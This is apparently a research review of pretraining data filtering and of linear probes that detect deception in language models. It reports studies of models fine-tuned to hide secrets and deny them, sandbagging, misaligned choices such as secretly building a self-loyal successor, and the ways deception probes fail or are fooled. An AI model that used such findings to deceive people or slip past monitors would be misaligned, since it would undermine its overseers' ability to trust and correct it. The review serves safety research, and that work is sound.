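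When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels used to filter out medical text, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors had less and less effect. This would make sense if the result depends on how often medical text still appears in the training data. A filter that misses 2 percent of medical tokens instead of 1 percent doubles their frequency, while going from 20 to 21 percent raises it by only 5 percent.

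A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing every token that might be medical. This also removes useful text and makes the model worse at everything, but in experiments on models with up to 521 million parameters, larger models came closer to losing only medical knowledge. Filtering also has to start early, because waiting until 40 percent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective.

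### Training against the excluded text

Filtering gives the excluded documents a weight of zero in the loss. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, in effect give some of them a negative weight. They removed the most medical fifth of their web text and trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the model *worse* at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. Leaving out the adjustments their optimisers make, the two kinds of step are

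$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{kept}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ sets the strength of the suppression.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. For models with about a billion parameters, this took 0.10 million tokens after document filtering, 0.23 million after token filtering and 2.09 million after DETER. The smallest models needed three times as many tokens after DETER as after document filtering, and the largest needed twenty times as many. DETER barely affected performance on general text, but it harmed performance on biology somewhat more than document filtering did.

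The advantage may be smaller than it appears from these figures. After a longer attack, the models trained with token filtering and those trained with DETER performed equally well on medical exam questions. And 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the amount used in pretraining, so the extra training would be a minor burden for an attacker with suitable text.

It is also odd that the effect of document filtering lasted for only 0.10 million tokens of further training here, when it lasted for up to 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' models. Their models were larger and had trained on far more text, and the topics differed, but the measure of recovery probably matters too. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a test question often requires a particular fact.

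### Why filtering works better on facts than on behaviour

Filtering out toxic and otherwise harmful text has been much less successful. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues' experiments, one of which was trained on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples of compliance.

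O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not on propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. The difference may depend on what a model could rebuild from the remaining text. Removing the few documents that report an arbitrary laboratory measurement removes the information, because nothing else in the data implies it. But a model could still form insults from common words and patterns. Compliance depends even less on the removed text, because a model that has learned to follow harmless instructions will tend to follow harmful ones too, unless it learns to refuse.

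If this is right, filtering should also affect knowledge less when it shares more with the remaining data. The protein experiments partly test this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses, performance dropped mainly on those families, so the model couldn't recover what it needed from the others. But in the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how they affect its fitness, roughly how well it does its job. Stability presumably depends more on rules that all proteins follow, which the model can learn from the proteins that remain.

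Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only closed 63 percent of its original gap on viral proteins. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so the filtered model remained behind.

Similarly, Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps of it in English documents. French is highly structured, so each scrap helps with many other sentences, while a scrap containing one arbitrary fact teaches only that fact. The effect of filtering may therefore depend on whether a model can infer the removed material from other text, which is possible for some knowledge but not all. A dangerous skill that consists mostly of general reasoning could survive a filter that removes specialised facts.

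The contrast between knowledge and behaviour is also uncertain, because the studies used different models and tests. O'Brien and colleagues' own models had 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training, while those from Maini and colleagues were smaller and had learned to follow instructions. None of these studies filtered both facts and toxic text from the same model's data and then tried to restore both in the same way. Filtering did reduce toxicity in Li and colleagues' experiment, where the model trained without 4chan posts was the less toxic one until the researchers applied steering. But the reduction does not seem durable, and the same concern applies to proposals to filter out text about AI systems misbehaving.

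### Recognising the topic afterwards

A filtered model may still need to recognise the dangerous topic, for instance to refuse questions about it when a user supplies the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues didn't train a probe to test whether their filtered models can do this. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using dangerous text in the prompt, which suggests they could distinguish it from other text. But circuit breaking involves training on dangerous text, so the models may have learned the distinction then.

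The only direct measurements here come from Rathi and Radford's medical models, in which probes could still pick out the unfamiliar medical tokens. In their refusal experiment, the model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

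Familiarity could explain this difference too. Document filtering leaves medical words scattered through the remaining text, so they are more familiar to the model and stand out less. These remaining words may also help with finer distinctions, since models trained with document filtering told neurology from infectious disease better than models trained with token filtering. However, the researchers ran that comparison only on models with 61 million parameters, and larger models might do better.

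If dangerous biology behaves like medicine, a probe on a thoroughly filtered model could flag the whole field as unfamiliar but be poor at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones within it. A company that runs the model on its own servers could address this with a separate classifier trained on the excluded documents. That doesn't work for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloads it can leave the classifier out.

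In their work on DETER, Glarou and Jaggi did not train probes to test whether a suppressed model can still recognise a medical question. They also leave for future work the question of whether suppression removes the remaining medical knowledge or changes how the model organises it.

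## Whether deception is rare in training data, and how well it can be detected

Whether deception is rare depends on what one counts. At least four frequencies matter, and theories about frequency predict something different for each.

Text about lying is common, so a language model should represent lying in general fairly clearly. The features for betrayal and secrecy that dictionary learning found in Claude 3 Sonnet fit that prediction.

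Text about AI systems that deceive people is much rarer than text about deception in general. Its frequency should affect how well a model represents a deceptive AI as distinct from a deceptive person. It may also affect the model's behaviour, because post-training teaches the model to write as an AI assistant, and its predictions about how AI assistants behave depend partly on the text about them in its training data.

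A model's own deception during training occurs mainly in post-training, when the model writes answers and developers reward some of them. If graders notice lies and penalise them, the model may come to better represent the difference between lies and honest answers. But the reward also favours lies that graders miss.

How often a model deceives people in deployment affects how many real examples researchers can collect and what share of a detector's alarms are correct. Those deceptive conversations change the model's parameters only if developers later train on them.

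Researchers seem to have counted almost none of the deception in training data. The closest figure comes from *Alignment Pretraining* by Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), whose blocklist flagged 9.3 percent of a pretraining dataset, or about 46.5 billion tokens. The blocklist targeted AI-related text of any kind, along with hostile portrayals of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. It wasn't designed to find human deception, such as a novel about a con artist, so the figure doesn't measure how common lying is. Text about deceptive AI is probably a small part of what was flagged.

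### Changing what a model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, makes the model behave worse. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer, better documents and multiple-choice questions, a stage called "midtraining". For one model, they replaced the flagged text with other text from the same dataset. For others, they kept the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the data, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and takes either the misaligned or the aligned option.

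The test consisted of 4,174 questions with two options each, on subjects such as deception and power-seeking. One question asks an AI that is designing its successor whether to make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or to the AI's own goals while appearing to comply. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios behind 2,671 of the questions. On those, the models chose the misaligned option this often:

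| Training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| AI-related text removed | 30.9% | 27.7% |
| Misalignment text added throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misalignment text added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misalignment text added in a final billion tokens | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Alignment text added throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |

(For the last column, the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.)

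A model that picked options at random would score 50 percent, so "45 percent misaligned" is less bad than it sounds. Before post-training, neither the unfiltered model nor the one with misalignment text added throughout had much of a preference on average. The alignment text had a much clearer effect.

The effects weren't proportional to the amount of text. Removing 9.3 percent of the data lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, while adding 1 percent of alignment text lowered it by 36. Well-known stories rewritten to include a kind AI companion had a much smaller effect than the synthetic documents, probably because they rarely put the AI in situations like those in the test. Alignment text also reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 percent on the 1,503 questions without matching documents, so the model didn't just memorise the scenarios. Misalignment text added throughout training left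 misaligned choices on those questions at 40 percent.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. Choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question is also very different from deceiving someone.

### Why extra misalignment text might have helped

Surprisingly, after identical post-training, the model trained with misalignment text added throughout chose the misaligned option less often than the unfiltered model. This held for all four system prompts tested and for the questions without matching documents.

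They suggest that the cause may be the same as in the experiment with 4chan posts, where early exposure to toxic text seemed to make toxicity easier to suppress later. The table offers some support. Misaligned choices fell by 25 to 31 points in the three models given misalignment text, compared with 11 in the unfiltered model. Models that start higher have further to fall, however, and the two that received the text late still ended up worse than the unfiltered one. (They also saw about a tenth as much of it, so this doesn't refute an explanation based on long exposure.)

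A bigger problem for the post-training explanation is that misaligned choices dropped substantially before post-training began. The drop came during the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, in the model that received misalignment text throughout, and the share of that text was the same as before. Post-training therefore can't be the whole explanation. Tice and colleagues call the drop unexpected and found no obvious mistake in their set-up that would explain it.

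The synthetic documents also explain why the AI rejected the other option. A model trained on thousands of them learns which choice counts as aligned, even if the AI in the documents never makes that choice. Post-training might make use of that knowledge. Probing the models for a clearer misalignment direction would test the suggested explanation more directly, and the researchers have released the models so others can do this.

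Exposure that makes a bad behaviour easier to train away might also make it easier to bring back. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data in which researchers varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model to misbehave on one narrow task. On the hardest task, misbehaviour spread to other areas about 7 percent of the time when 32.5 percent of the examples were misaligned, the smallest share tested, and 15 percent of the time when all of them were. On the easiest task, the share made little difference.

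### A probe trained on whale facts

Most recent attempts to detect deception from a model's activations build on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and followed both instructions with the same factual statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They then trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart from the activations. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would pick up the intention to deceive rather than whether the statement was true.

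Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 in settings very different from whale facts, such as a simulated trader concealing insider trading.

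They also reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to reproduce this result at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the released code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. When they set the threshold as the original paper describes, the probe caught 73.2 percent of deceptive responses.

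The probe also flags fiction and role-play. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) gives an example in which a model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe may be responding to a mismatch between the answer and the role, which called for a lie.

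Failures like these could mean that the model represents deception too weakly to detect, that "deception" covers several things the model represents along different directions, or that the probe learned the wrong direction from its training examples.

### Is the representation too weak?

If the representation were weak, a probe should do badly even when it trains on examples from the setting where researchers test it. In three 2026 studies, such probes did well:

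| Study | Test | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the test setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Ten datasets, Gemma 2 9B | 0.689 on average | At least 0.993 on nine of the ten |
| Yoo and Skapars | Deliberate underperformance, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.606 | 0.869 |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Four datasets, Mistral Small 24B | 0.41 on average | 0.93 on average |

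Activations differ between lies and honest answers in these comparisons, but a probe trained on the test setting may be detecting length or topic instead of deception.

Yoo and Skapars (2026) give better evidence in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe only on role-play scenarios and tested it on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe scored 0.606 when it used all the activations. They then split the role-play activations into principal components and searched for a small set on which the probe would transfer to sandbagging. With about 14 components, it scored 0.832. The search used labelled sandbagging examples to choose the components, but the probe's weights came entirely from role-play. So the role-play activations contained a direction that works for sandbagging, but ordinary probe training didn't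 find it.

Variance did not reliably indicate which components would transfer, and picking the same number of components with the most variance worked far worse on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars also had a language model read the texts at each end of each component and judge which components looked general, without any sandbagging examples. This raised the score only to 0.662, so finding the right components without labels remains hard.

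Lies also seem easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues instructed 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie in response to trivia questions they could answer correctly. All four of their detection methods worked better on the more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. One would expect this if larger models represent more concepts well, but the study covered only lies that the models were instructed to tell.

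### Several kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether detecting different kinds of deception requires different probes. They wrote honest and dishonest instructions for 16 kinds, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery, and trained a probe on each pair. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions accounted for 71 percent of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5 percent.

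The standard probe averaged 0.689 over ten datasets, the best single replacement averaged 0.721, and the best deception-specific probe for each dataset averaged 0.797. The last figure is inflated, because picking the best of 16 probes after seeing the results would raise the score even if the probes differed only by chance. But chance doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for a random choice.

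The 16 kinds of deception also overlap heavily. Probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, tricks, white lies and false alarms gave very similar scores to the same responses, and all 16 probes fell into four clusters. On artificial examples of each kind, the matching probe ranked in the top three in only half the cases. There are probably several deception directions, but far fewer than there are words for deception.

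Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and found that they transferred poorly to lies from a separate benchmark. A standard linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.47, where chance is 0.5. When a model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous, the probe's AUROC was about 0.13, meaning it rated the honest answer as more deceptive in roughly 87 percent of pairs. Training on all three kinds of lies together was never the best option, and features from a sparse autoencoder worked no better than ordinary activations.

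Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these two kinds of lies in opposite ways, but there are simpler explanations. A false denial of dangerous knowledge looks much like a refusal, which post-training rewards, so the probe may have been responding to good behaviour in general. Cooney and colleagues also found labelling errors in this group of tests.

### What the probe's examples teach it

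In most probe training data, the honest answers are also the ones that follow instructions and the ones the model was most likely to give. A probe trained on this data to detect honesty may therefore detect one of these other properties instead.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, pulled the properties apart. In one test, the model had to answer a simple sum in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so that only the wrong answer followed the instruction. Scores for all but one of the earlier probes fell between 0.03 and 0.39, which means that they mostly rated the wrong answer as the honest one. (The exception scored far below chance on other tests, so its success here isn't reassuring.)

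They also had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. At first, each false answer followed the character's prompt and each true answer followed an ordinary one. In this setup, a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.86 on Llama 3.3 70B. Its score dropped to 0.44 when both answers followed the character's prompt, which showed that much of its earlier performance had come from detecting the prompt.

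Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. A third of its examples included an instruction to give the wrong answer, so obeying the instruction meant saying something false. This probe was as simple as the earlier ones but scored 0.976 on the characters, so the information had already been available to a linear probe.

This is the strongest evidence that the training examples are the problem, but it has two limits. A model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't lying, so the probe may detect falsehood rather than deception and might miss someone who misleads with true statements. The researchers also knew which confusions to guard against. In Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all their tests for confusions almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 on the characters, so there are probably other confusions that nobody has identified.

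The same problem makes near-perfect results hard to interpret. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained a probe on lies about geography and reports a score of 1.0 on lies about science and history. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt. Another method in the paper identifies the lie by comparing an honest and a deceptive answer to the same question. This works in an experiment but not for a monitor that has access to only one answer.

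### Lies that come from training

Almost all the lies described so far came from a prompt that asked for them or gave the model a reason to lie. The greater worry is a model that has learned during training to hide something. To study this, Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen to produce 13 models with secrets. One treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It writes in its private reasoning that it knows the gender and should deny knowing it, and it uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French.

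A model trained to repeat a falsehood might have come to believe it, or might be producing it by reflex, so it is important to check whether the model believes the opposite of what it says. An examination of seven earlier families of such models found little evidence that most of them did.

On the new models, the probes did much worse. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left alone, so 0.5 is chance:

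| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the private reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

Part of the drop occurred because the researchers had set the alarm threshold using ordinary conversations, and it no longer suited these models. The AUROC of the first two probes fell only to 0.75, so they still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often.

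These results fit poorly with the simplest prediction from frequency. Fine-tuning had given the models plenty of practice at their own deception, yet the probes detected it less well than lies the models told on request. Practice may have produced a clear direction that differs from the one the probes had learned, or it may have made the denials so routine that the model barely represents them as lies. The "did you lie?" probe worked well when a prompt alone made a model hide the user's gender, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused that probe's failure on the models trained to do this. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did badly on this behaviour whether it came from prompting or fine-tuning.

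The evidence suggests that when probes fail to detect deception, it is mostly because of the examples researchers use to train them, and partly because there are several kinds of deception. Little evidence suggests that models represent deception weakly because it is rare in pretraining text, but they may have a weak representation of lies that come from training.

Better examples are hard to get. Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no examples of a highly capable, misaligned model lying to protect its goals. Waiting for milder cases to occur on their own is slow. When Nyoma put social pressure on a small model without telling it to lie, it gave in to the pressure on one of 27 facts that it knew. Labelling examples is also circular, because deciding that an answer is a lie requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers can therefore study only lies that some other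 method has already exposed, and these may be the easiest to detect.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose that researchers solve all of this and build a probe that catches 95 percent of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1 percent of honest ones. Suppose also that a deployed model deceives someone in one response out of 10,000. (The rate is invented, since nobody has measured the real one.) Out of a million responses, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is correct is

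$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0094$$

or about 0.9 percent. In a laboratory test where half the responses are lies, 99 percent of the same probe's alarms would be correct.

Catching more lies barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the probe caught every lie, only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct. That share depends mainly on the false alarm rate, which would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.01 percent before half the alarms were correct. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model represents deception, so a clearer representation helps only if it reduces false alarms, and it can't prevent those caused by poorly chosen training examples.

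Current tests are too small to show whether a probe meets that standard. Cooney and colleagues' set of prompted lies, one of the broader ones, contains about 2,500 honest responses. Even if a probe raised no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.12 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, only about 7 percent of its alarms in the example would be correct. Ruling out a rate above 0.01 percent would take around 30,000 honest responses without a false alarm, and they would have to include the fiction and role-play that trigger these probes.

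A probe with a 1 percent false alarm rate can still be useful for deciding what to check next. A response is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive once the probe flags it, and the probe narrows a million responses to about 10,000. If a second detector had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about 47 percent of the responses flagged by both would be deceptive, and those responses would include 90 percent of the lies. But two probes trained on similar examples are likely to misclassify the same short story.

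Auditors can also raise the base rate of lies by asking a model directly about what it might be hiding, instead of waiting for it to lie in ordinary use. If the model lies in half of its answers, the probe's alarms are as reliable as in the laboratory. This works only if the auditors think of the right questions and the probe can detect that kind of lie.
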